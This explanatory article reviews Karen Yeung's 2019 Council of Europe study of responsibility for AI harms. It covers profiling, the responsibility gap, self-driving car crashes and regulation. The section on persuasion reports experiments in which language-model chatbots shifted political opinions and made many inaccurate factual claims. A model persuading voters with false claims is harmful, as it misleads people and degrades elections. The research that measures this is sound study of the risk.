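# Responsibility and AI: the 2019 Council of Europe study by Karen Yeung

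## What is the study, and what threats to human rights does it describe?

*Responsibility and AI* (2019) is a study of who should answer for the harm and the human rights violations that artificial intelligence (AI) causes. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, wrote it for the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union and exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), obliges member states to secure rights such as the right to life and the right to a fair trial. A person who has tried the national courts without success can bring a case against a state before the European Court of Human Rights.

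The Committee of Ministers, through which the member governments run the Council of Europe, asked for a study of how new digital technologies affect human rights, to guide future standards. It approved an expert committee, known as MSI-AUT, to do the work. The 13 members included professors of law, informatics and philosophy, officials from Switzerland, Slovenia and Greece, and a lawyer from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. At their first meeting, on 6 and 7 March 2018, they chose responsibility as the subject, and Yeung, one of the members, became rapporteur, the person who prepares the text. Her draft, *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)* (2018), is dated 9 November. The Council of Europe printed the final version in September 2019 and presented it to the public on 9 October, in *Focus on responsible AI* (2019). The study is neither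 law nor official policy, and according to a notice at the front, the opinions are the authors' own.

Yeung uses the European Commission's definition of AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. She considers technology that existed in 2019 or seemed plausible within five years. She assumes that AI built for particular tasks will keep improving, but not that anyone will build a machine with general intelligence. She excludes military uses and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. Because she draws on scholarship in law, philosophy, the social sciences and computer science rather than the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, she explains how a technology could interfere with a right but seldom whether a judge would find a violation.

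Most of the systems Yeung considers use machine learning, so they extract patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The developers set the overall goal and the system works out the intermediate steps. Yeung compares a self-driving vacuum cleaner with a self-driving car. The basic design is the same, but the car's behaviour is much harder to foresee because a road changes far more than a living room does.

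### Responsibility, violations and harm

Yeung uses "responsibility" mainly to mean holding people and organisations to account for what their conduct does to others. Prospective responsibility consists of duties to prevent harm and wrongs, while historic responsibility concerns who must answer for what has already happened. Yeung wants a legal order to provide for both, because prevention sometimes fails and victims then need someone who is obliged to repair the harm.

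She also distinguishes the violation of a right from tangible harm, by which she means damage to health, property or the environment. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing napalm, for breaking its rule against nudity. Yeung treats the removal as a violation of freedom of expression that did no substantial tangible harm. If a self-driving car injures a wild animal, it causes tangible harm without violating a right. If the car kills a pedestrian, the death is a tangible harm and also a violation of the pedestrian's right to life under Article 2.

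The distinction matters because a law that reacts only to injury and damage would miss most of what concerns Yeung. The ECHR binds states, not companies, so the Facebook example depends on a national law that obliges private companies as well as public bodies to respect human rights. Yeung assumes such a law later in the study. Without one, Facebook's removal of the photograph may be objectionable without being a violation for which the company can be held legally responsible.

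### How profiling threatens four rights

Yeung describes the threats from profiling in most detail. An organisation collects data about a whole population, looks for patterns, uses them to predict what a particular person will want or do, and sorts people by those predictions. Retailers profile people to find likely buyers, political campaigns to find persuadable voters, and criminal justice authorities to estimate how dangerous a suspect or convict is.

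Article 6 of the ECHR protects the right to a fair trial, which includes people's right to know the reasons for decisions that seriously affect them. In practice, people scored by an algorithm can hardly contest the score, the reasoning or the underlying data. The obstacle can be technical, since even the developers of a neural network (a model that stores what it has learned as a large number of numerical weights) may be unable to say why it produced a given result. It can also be legal, because owners keep their algorithms as trade secrets, usually arguing that disclosure would let people game the system. Yeung worries most about custody and sentencing decisions, where such tools were in use mainly in the United States and were spreading to the United Kingdom. The link to a fair trial is clear in those cases but much looser when a retailer scores its customers, and she does not work out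 where Article 6 stops applying.

Combining records about a person can threaten their privacy, which Article 8 protects. A record of purchases or of pages visited may be harmless by itself, but merged with other records it can allow accurate guesses about intimate matters, such as sexual orientation, that the person never disclosed to anybody. Organisations can then reuse the data for purposes the person could not have predicted. European data protection law gives people rights against this, including rights to learn the reasoning behind automated processing and to object to it, but Yeung doubts that these rights protect people effectively in practice.

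Freedom of expression, under Article 10, covers receiving information as well as imparting it. Search engines and social media platforms use algorithms to decide what people see, and most readers are unlikely to see a page that ranks low. Yeung adds that the owners design these algorithms to serve their commercial interests. Platforms also use automated filters to remove extremist material, and pressure on them to do so grew after the live-streamed terrorist attack in Christchurch in 2019. An interference with expression must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate purpose and be necessary in a democratic society. But when a government presses companies to remove "extremist" content voluntarily, the companies decide what counts as extremist, with little outside scrutiny. The filters of 2019 could not detect irony or critical analysis, so they were likely to take down harmless and even valuable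 speech. Yeung accepts that leaving everything up would not solve the problem, since the same platforms carry harmful speech around the world in real time.

Article 14 prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other rights. Bias can enter a machine learning system through its developers, its model or its training data, or when an organisation puts it to use. If past decisions disadvantaged a group, a system trained on records of those decisions may repeat the disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Yeung's main illustration is again American sentencing and custody. She cites the news organisation ProPublica, which alleged in 2016 that a risk-scoring tool was biased against Black defendants, and her footnote also cites a reply disputing the finding.

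### Risks to society as a whole

Some of Yeung's concerns about profiling go beyond what any individual could claim. Profiling needs surveillance of entire populations, most of it invisible to the people concerned. She gives examples from China, where facial recognition was coming to the Beijing subway, had located a suspected fugitive at a pop concert and, in some schools, alerted teachers to distracted pupils. She argues that privacy has a collective side, because once observation is everywhere, no individual can choose a private life, whatever their formal rights.

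Personalised pricing is a less sinister case. A traditional shop offers everyone the same goods at the same prices, but an online retailer can show each customer a separate shop front and use a profile to estimate the most that customer would pay. This may be lawful, as long as it does not track a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Yeung fears that it would erode social solidarity if it became widespread, but she offers no evidence that it had become widespread or that solidarity had suffered.

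Profiles also make it possible to manipulate people by arranging what they see around their predicted interests and weaknesses. Yeung thinks that this threatens personal autonomy and, when the target is an electorate, the right to free elections in the ECHR's first protocol. Her underlying, more philosophical objection is that profiling treats people as objects, because it singles them out on the basis of a correlation without offering any reason that they could recognise or dispute. Companies also experiment on their users by showing different versions of a service to different groups and comparing how the groups behave, without the ethical review that universities require for research on human subjects.

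Yeung lists six further risks that she presents as independent of profiling:

- Attackers may target safety-critical systems, or the systems may fail or have an unethical design.
- Machines may replace human contact where it matters most, as in the care of children and the elderly.
- People may avoid useful services, such as medical tests, for fear that someone will reuse their data against them.
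- Platforms take the profits of automation while maintaining that no human staff could supervise it fully, an argument that leads to the "responsibility gap".
- Private developers settle questions of public value. Tools that score a prisoner's risk of reoffending, for instance, have served public protection alone, although criminal justice has other aims.
- Badly paid workers, often in poor countries, train the algorithms and clean up after them.

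The groups overlap somewhat. As Yeung explains it, the fear of data reuse is largely a fear of being profiled.

### Why individual complaints may fail

Two of Yeung's examples show how a system can do damage that rights, as currently enforced, barely address. One is a navigation app that finds each driver the fastest route in current traffic. Each recommendation is harmless and helpful on its own, but together they send many cars down particular streets, where residents get noise, exhaust fumes and congestion that residents elsewhere are spared. Nobody asked these residents, who may never have used the app, and a private company has in effect decided how to distribute the burdens of a city's traffic.

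In the other example, a campaign sends misleading political messages to selected voters, and one of them votes for a candidate she would otherwise have rejected. She has little reason to sue, because she has lost only one vote and a legal case takes time and money. But if the campaign has misled many thousands of people, it may have damaged the election. This is a collective action problem, because the total harm is large but each person's share is too small to make complaining worthwhile.

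The examples differ slightly. A resident with lorries under the bedroom window may have enough motive to complain but has no obvious right to invoke. Yeung leaves open whether Article 8, which protects the home as well as private life, would help.

Yeung gives three reasons why existing human rights institutions may struggle. First, people often cannot tell that a system has evaluated them, let alone infringed their rights, and the remedy on offer may not be the one they want. For example, someone who got worse terms than a neighbour may want the same terms, not an explanation. Second, the collective action problem persists unless the law allows collective complaints or gives a public body the means to act. Third, and most fundamentally, human rights law deals mainly with individual claims, while many of the dangers concern what she calls the socio-technical foundations of rights, the social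 and technical conditions people need to act as moral agents and use their rights at all. She concludes that human rights thinking itself may need renewal.

An imbalance of power makes these threats worse. The companies observe their users continuously and in detail, while the users know almost nothing about the companies.

### Does the evidence support the fear of manipulation?

Yeung bases her account of the threats on academic literature, official reports, journalism and hypothetical cases, and presents no data of her own. This is enough to explain many of the mechanisms. For example, it is clear without a survey that a defendant cannot challenge a score whose basis is secret. Her sources are much less useful for judging how often these things happen or how large the effects are, as Yeung acknowledges by frequently writing "may" and "could". On manipulation, however, a good deal of evidence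 is now available to compare with her account.

Yeung's main illustration is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from Facebook profiles. She describes the affair inconsistently. In one passage she writes that it is "alleged" that the profiles were collected illegally to sway voters, but a few pages later she writes that the affair "vividly illustrates" the manipulation of voting behaviour at scale before the 2016 American election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union that year.

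The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated for three years and examined 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. The ICO's final letter to Parliament, signed by the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, on 2 October 2020, confirms that data was misused on a very large scale. About 300,000 people had used a personality quiz app that also gathered data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The app's creator passed data on some 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica and its parent company.

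The letter gives much less support to the claim about manipulation. Denham found that the company had no part in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. She suspected that campaigners had used the data in the American presidential election, but her investigators could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had relied on it. The company mostly used standard methods built on freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for people in it, and its own staff doubted its public boasts. The ICO did not measure whether the advertisements changed anybody's vote. Yeung wrote a year before the letter and could not have known all of this. Still, the referendum part of her example fails, and the American part shows an attempt at manipulation but not that it worked.

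Experiments can measure the effect of personalisation more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal data such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point in any of the three experiments. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect far more, from 8.34 points to 10.60.

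That fits poorly with Yeung's account of how manipulation works, but it is hardly reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a shift of 15.9 points when every technique was combined, and 29.7% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses a similar experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves. Scientific American reported larger effects among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

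Researchers have not settled how much personal data helps persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting, and notes that most earlier work concerned public policy and used British and American participants. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, citing an experiment in which it reportedly raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But according to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, which cites the same figure, the experiment compared GPT-4, given personal information, with human opponents, and GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. That comparison does not separate the effect of the data from the model's existing ability to persuade. The comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues isolate the effect of the data and use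 a far larger sample, so they deserve more weight on this point.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while that of expert human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

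None of these experiments quite reproduces what Yeung feared, which was a hidden and continuous adjustment of what people see, aimed at their weaknesses. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. This may matter, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the United Kingdom, found that disclosing the intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive. Covert influence could therefore be stronger than the election experiments suggest, though it could also be weaker, since few people may sit through a long political argument with a machine outside a paid survey.

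Yeung was right to expect that AI could move political opinion on a large scale, and the case for that is stronger now than in 2019. Her explanation, that this power comes from detailed knowledge of each person, has turned out to be less well supported. If a chatbot persuades mainly by producing many claims, many of them false, tighter control of personal data will do little to stop it, and the danger is more to public debate and elections than to privacy under Article 8.

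## Who is responsible when an AI system does harm or violates a right?

When a chatbot misleads voters or a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the developers can often truthfully say that they didn't want the outcome and couldn't have predicted it. Andreas Matthias (2004) based a philosophical argument on this point in *The responsibility gap*, and Yeung answers it in part of her third chapter.

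### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who runs it within the specification accepts the consequences. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

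A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its rules can change while it runs. Matthias describes how developers gradually lose control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can correct it, but the developer of a neural network can only test it and infer what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often after delivery, so the developer must allow some errors. In genetic programming, where programs evolve through variation and selection, the developer does not even write the final program. An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a web crawler, may also act where its maker cannot see it.

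Matthias gives the example of elevators that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly held responsible for what they do. He thinks society will not give them up and therefore faces a responsibility gap.

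Two of his footnotes make the gap look smaller. In one, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning. In the other, he argues that even if 97% of elevators perform close to their optimum, this statistic is useless for settling responsibility because it does not guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only in this general way. For example, we blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though the driver cannot predict which child will run into the road.

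### How good is Yeung's reply?

Yeung objects that Matthias assumes a choice-based theory, under which people deserve blame only for what they freely chose. Such a theory focuses on the person who acted and neglects the victim. Following the legal scholar Peter Cane, she argues that legal responsibility also reflects everyone's interest in the security of their person and property, which is why legislators and judges sometimes hold people liable for harm they did not choose. She also doubts that a machine's autonomy breaks the causal link between its developers and the harm, because identifying "the cause" of an event is partly a matter of interpretation.

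This answers only half of Matthias's thesis, which is that the manufacturer cannot fairly bear either moral responsibility or legal liability. Yeung shows that someone can be liable without being to blame, but she does not show that anybody deserves blame. A bereaved family may still want to know who did wrong after someone has compensated them.

In the chapter summary of her 2018 draft, Yeung conceded that complex systems might do things their developers could not reasonably foresee, and that on a choice-based theory it would be unjust to hold the developers responsible. She wrote that existing conceptions of moral responsibility "struggle" with such cases. The final Council of Europe text omits this passage, although her main argument against Matthias is the same in both versions.

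Philosophers still disagree about the responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides them into fatalists, who think nothing can close it; deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope; and a group in between, who propose new forms of responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that a system built on optimisation cannot answer to norms, so it cannot take over any share of responsibility, and all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But this does not answer Matthias's worry that nobody is responsible, because showing that the machine is not responsible does not show that a human is. The paper is more convincing about what people control: designers choose the architecture, deployers choose the setting, and operators choose whether to verify the output.

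*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that there is a responsibility gap in criminal law, because no user, developer or deployer completely controls an AI agent and the agent itself cannot be guilty. Complete control is a very demanding test. Most dog owners don't completely control their dogs, yet they can be held responsible for the harm their dogs do. But the gap is probably hardest to close in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and few people would want to imprison a developer who had neither.

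The responsibility gap therefore seems real but narrower than Matthias thought. It is most plausible when even a careful developer had no reason to expect that kind of harm. If developers could have predicted the kind of harm but not the particular instance, they can be to blame for choosing to release the system.

### Is responsibility for rights violations strict?

Yeung goes further on human rights, arguing that they protect such fundamental values that any interference with them attracts responsibility without proof of fault. If national law obliged Facebook to respect freedom of expression, it would not matter whether a person or a filter had removed the Vietnam photograph. She describes this strict responsibility as widely accepted, but human rights law does not quite support that claim.

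An interference with a right is not always a violation. The ECHR allows interference with expression under certain conditions, and much the same conditions apply to its rights to private life, religion and assembly. A judge would have to apply a similar test to Facebook before calling the removal a violation. This would mean examining the reasons for the decision, which is different from asking whether anybody was at fault.

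The claim has a bigger problem when a private party does the damage, as in many of Yeung's examples. Because the ECHR binds only states, the European Court of Human Rights has to ask whether the state should have protected the victim. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and shot his father dead, and the family argued that the police should have prevented it. The court required proof that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and that they failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. It found no violation of the right to life. This test is close to negligence, and under it a state would not be responsible for a death caused by an AI system it had no reason to think dangerous. In her footnote on private infringements, Yeung herself refers to a duty to take "reasonable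 measures", which is not strict either.

Yeung cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, as the source for strict responsibility. Under these principles, companies should practise due diligence, which means finding out how their activities could affect human rights and acting to prevent or reduce the damage. A company can do this carefully and still cause harm. It should then help repair that harm, and its due diligence does not automatically excuse it. But the principles are not binding and do not create strict legal liability.

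Yeung's claim about strict responsibility is partly right. When a public authority interferes with a right and cannot justify it, the victim does not have to prove that any official intended or foresaw the result. A government could not defend an arbitrary detention by saying that an autonomous system had recommended it for reasons nobody understood. Private companies, however, bear strict responsibility only where national law imposes it, so for them Yeung is describing what a legislature could do.

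### Four models for tangible harm

Yeung thinks it would be a mistake to expect one model of responsibility to fit every case of tangible harm. She outlines four, taken from Anglo-American law because she trained in it. They differ mainly in the control and knowledge they require.

| Model | Control required | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or culpability | A free and voluntary choice to act | Actual awareness of the relevant facts |
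| Negligence | Conduct that caused the harm | None, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk |
| Strict responsibility | A link to the violated right, the harmful product or the risky activity | None |
| Mandatory insurance | None | None |

Strict responsibility takes several forms. Right-based responsibility arises from entering a protected sphere, so a walker who strays onto private land by honest mistake is still trespassing. Outcome-based responsibility arises from causing a bad result. For example, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product. Activity-based responsibility arises from what people do or whom they employ. The operator of a nuclear plant may have to pay for an accident even without being at fault, and an employer is responsible for wrongs that employees commit at work.

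Mandatory insurance shifts attention from the person who caused the harm to the person who suffered it. Victims would claim from a fund, perhaps financed by the technology industry, or from policies that companies had to buy.

### The Uber crash under each model

Yeung applies some of these ideas to an accident in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In Yeung's account, the car misclassified her as another car, detected the error seconds before the collision and handed control back to the human driver, who could not prevent the crash.

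The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its report two months after the Council of Europe printed the study. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a different sequence of events. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

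The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the driver, because the company worried about false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The system never handed back control in the way Yeung describes. The operator, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

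Nobody intended to kill Herzberg, but the culpability model still applied to one person. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, meaning the offender consciously disregarded a serious risk. Yeung includes recklessness among the mental states covered by the culpability model.

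Under the negligence model, whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how one describes the risk. Yeung thinks the developers could hardly have foreseen that the self-driving car would mistake a woman with a bicycle and shopping bags for a vehicle, but could easily have foreseen that it would sometimes misclassify unusual objects and that someone might die as a result. No description of the risk is uniquely correct, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

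The NTSB's findings make the problem less troublesome here, because the case against Uber does not depend on the wrong label. Uber was testing unfinished software and relied on a human to catch its mistakes. Yet it supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the inattention that develops when a machine usually works. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone down to one operator per car less than five months before the crash. A reasonable company would have foreseen that an operator alone in a self-driving car might look away.

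This is a strong argument for negligence, but no court ruled on it. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in a damages claim. Uber settled with members of the family within two weeks of the crash.

Under strict responsibility for defective products, Yeung suggests that Uber's car might not count as defective, since it worked as its developers intended, or that it might, since it was unfit for its purpose. The second reading is better, because the one-second delay was dangerous even though it was intentional. But product liability is an awkward fit, because Uber was testing the car rather than selling it. An activity-based rule would be simpler, because Uber created the risk for its own benefit and the operator was working for Uber. Right-based responsibility could rest on Herzberg's right to life, but only if the law imposed a corresponding duty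 on private companies.

An insurance fund could have paid the family without any dispute about labels or design, but it would have added little because a wealthy company was easy to identify. It also would not have made Uber supervise its operators better unless the premiums depended on safety. Yeung sees more use for insurance when the responsible company is unknown, insolvent or defunct. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI agents that keep working after their owners have gone.

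Since all these models are workable, Yeung calls the choice among them a matter of social policy. A rule that protects victims better usually restricts developers more, and facts about the technology don't settle how much restriction is fair. For example, a legislature must decide whether a self-driving car should meet the standard of a careful human driver or the stricter regime for manufacturers. Yeung wants states to make such decisions openly and democratically. But she is not entirely neutral, because her conclusion appeals to reciprocity, the principle that those who profit from a technology must be responsible for its adverse consequences. That principle favours strict responsibility, and she does not explain why it should leave the choice so open.

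### When many people and machines contribute

The many hands problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996, arises when the responsible parties are hard to identify. The fault in an AI system may lie with the people who designed the model, labelled the data, wrote a later update or put the system to use. Each may have contributed too little to deserve the blame alone. Yeung replies that courts have long dealt with accidents involving several parties, and can award a victim compensation without singling out one culprit.

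A case against Tesla shows how a jury can hold a company partly responsible for a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while looking for a phone he had dropped. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

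The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Yeung anticipated much the same dispute about the standard of care. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was pending in the summer of 2026.

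One verdict is weak evidence of how the law will develop, especially as Tesla tends to settle such cases before trial. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a suit over a 2023 crash in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a parked fire truck. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. A settlement can compensate a family, but because this case settled, no jury decided whether the name was misleading.

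The Miami jury at least avoided putting all the blame on the nearest human. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed in this way a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her main example, which Yeung repeats, is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged as designed. The pilots suddenly had to take over amid alarms and confusing readings, and they made a series of errors. Elish argues that news coverage focused on those errors and neglected how automation had helped cause them.

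Yeung's other example is a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, when Autopilot failed to detect a truck and the driver did not react. Investigators found no specific defect, and responsibility fell on the driver because Tesla had warned its customers to stay attentive. But the investigators also faulted the design, finding that measuring the force on the steering wheel was a poor way to ensure that drivers were paying attention.

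Vasquez fits the idea only partly. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB also criticised Uber at length. However, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and paying attention was her job. She deserved some of the blame, but not necessarily all of it.

Keeping a human in charge may also fail because the human may not step in when the machine makes a mistake. Yeung quotes a warning that people who supervise an automated system may hesitate to overrule it, because they will bear the responsibility if the intervention goes wrong.

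Interactions between algorithms are even harder to supervise. Yeung mentions the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged for several minutes and then recovered. She writes that this happened "for no apparent reason", but regulators had reported in 2010 that a large automated sell order set off rapid reactions from other trading programs. Their explanation supports her argument. Each program can do roughly what its developers intended while the combination produces a result that no developer wanted, and testing the programs separately may not reveal the danger.

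Teams of AI agents could fail in a way that resembles the many hands problem if each agent leaves the checking to the others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a danger that responsibility for autonomous agents becomes too diffuse to have any force. Assigning one agent to check might help prevent harm, but it would not settle historic responsibility, because an AI agent cannot compensate anyone.

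## What must states do, and what measures does the study suggest?

By the time Yeung was writing, many technology companies had published their own codes of ethics for AI as public anger at them grew. Non-profit groups and the engineering association IEEE had published codes too. Yeung welcomes the codes as an admission that the ethics of AI is a public concern, but she does not think they protect people reliably.

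The codes set out in advance what people should do at each stage of designing, developing and deploying a system. Under the codes, people meet their responsibility by doing what their role requires, whatever happens next. The codes rarely cover who is to blame when a system does harm or who compensates the victim. Yeung takes this criticism from the researchers Liu and Zawieska, who call the result a "responsibility gap". Unlike the gap Matthias described, which came from machines that nobody fully controls, this one comes from what the companies chose to leave out, and a legislature could close it with an ordinary liability law.

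The public has no organised part in writing the codes, no independent body checks whether companies follow them, and nobody can punish a company that doesn't. Critics call this "ethics washing". Yeung would trust the codes more if the law supported them, outsiders helped to write them and an independent body checked compliance.

### The White House accord

A recent American agreement goes further than those codes but is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies in early December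 and set a deadline for the audits. By 31 December each company must have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and have hired an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

The outside auditor is an improvement on the codes that Yeung criticised. But the company hires the auditor, who may hesitate to offend a paying client. Financial auditors have the same problem, which the law addresses partly by giving them legal duties of their own. The accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Internal teams, audits, control standards and board reviews are all ways to prevent harm, so none of them determines who must compensate a victim.

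Most of Yeung's criticism therefore still applies. That could change, because the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### From the ECHR to national law

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the ECHR gives states positive obligations, which are duties to act so that people can enjoy their rights. A state must therefore protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials. Yeung concludes that states must give victims an effective remedy and pass laws that require technology companies to respect human rights. A company that broke such a law would answer to a national court or regulator. If a state had no adequate law, the victim could bring a case against the state.

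This is right in principle but leaves open much of what states must do. As the Osman case showed, the court asks whether the state took reasonable steps, and Yeung notes that the protection required depends on the right in question. A state that did nothing about dangerous AI systems might well breach the ECHR, but one that relied on inspections rather than impact assessments probably would not. Most of the measures Yeung discusses are ways for states to meet their obligations rather than specific requirements of the ECHR.

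Even a good law achieves little if individuals have to sue to enforce it. Yeung observes that courts are better at remedying large harms to a few people than small harms to many. A voter misled by a message, for example, would have to prove that it changed her vote. Yeung therefore wants well-funded public authorities with the power to enforce the law, and suggests that people may also need a convenient way to complain collectively.

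### Checks before, during and after use

Yeung particularly emphasizes prevention. She thinks leading technology companies tend to release products quickly and deal with the consequences later, when it may be too late to withdraw the products. She discusses several measures that could help and attaches conditions to each.

Some of the measures the study suggests are technical. Engineers first built legal rules into software to protect copyright, and later did the same for privacy. Yeung hopes they can now do it for human rights more generally. Explainable AI is meant to help users understand a system's outputs, which might help a defendant contest a risk score. Fairness-aware methods are meant to detect and correct bias. Measures like these can work continuously while a system runs, whereas regulators usually act before or after.

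Engineers cannot decide by technical means alone what counts as fair. A risk score can be equally accurate for two groups overall and still wrongly label members of one group as dangerous more often. Yeung wants lawyers and social scientists to work with engineers on such conflicts between kinds of equality. She also wants the law to support technical measures, and she wants an independent authority to check that they work. Otherwise, she warns, these measures could become another form of ethics washing.

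In a human rights impact assessment, an organisation or an outsider works out which rights a system might interfere with and changes the design accordingly before the system is put to use. European data protection law already requires a narrower assessment when data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation that controls the data does this assessment itself, and Yeung describes it as largely concerned with data quality and security. A human rights assessment would cover all the rights at stake and could extend to a company's whole business. Yeung says organisations would need to apply a rigorous method consistently and in good faith. Otherwise, they may fill in the forms without changing anything.

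Algorithmic auditing tests a system already in use. This matters for systems that keep learning, since an assessment made before release may soon be out of date. Yeung mentions a proposal by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier for a new profession of "algorithmists", some working inside companies and others checking from outside, much as accountants do. The White House accord divides the work in a similar way. However, Yeung has in mind a system established by law, in which an external authority with its own technical specialists periodically reviews at least the high-risk systems.

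All these conditions reflect a standard account of regulation, which requires setting standards, gathering information about whether companies meet them, and acting against those that don't. Yeung adds that the people affected should help set the standards, and that the authority should be independent and have enough money and power to investigate and punish. An explainable system or a thorough audit supplies information but does not by itself make a company act on it.

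### Do human rights need a new vocabulary?

Yeung doubts that better enforcement of rights would be enough, partly because some of the rights are too narrow. For example, data protection law lets people demand human intervention in a fully automated decision, but not in a partly automated one.

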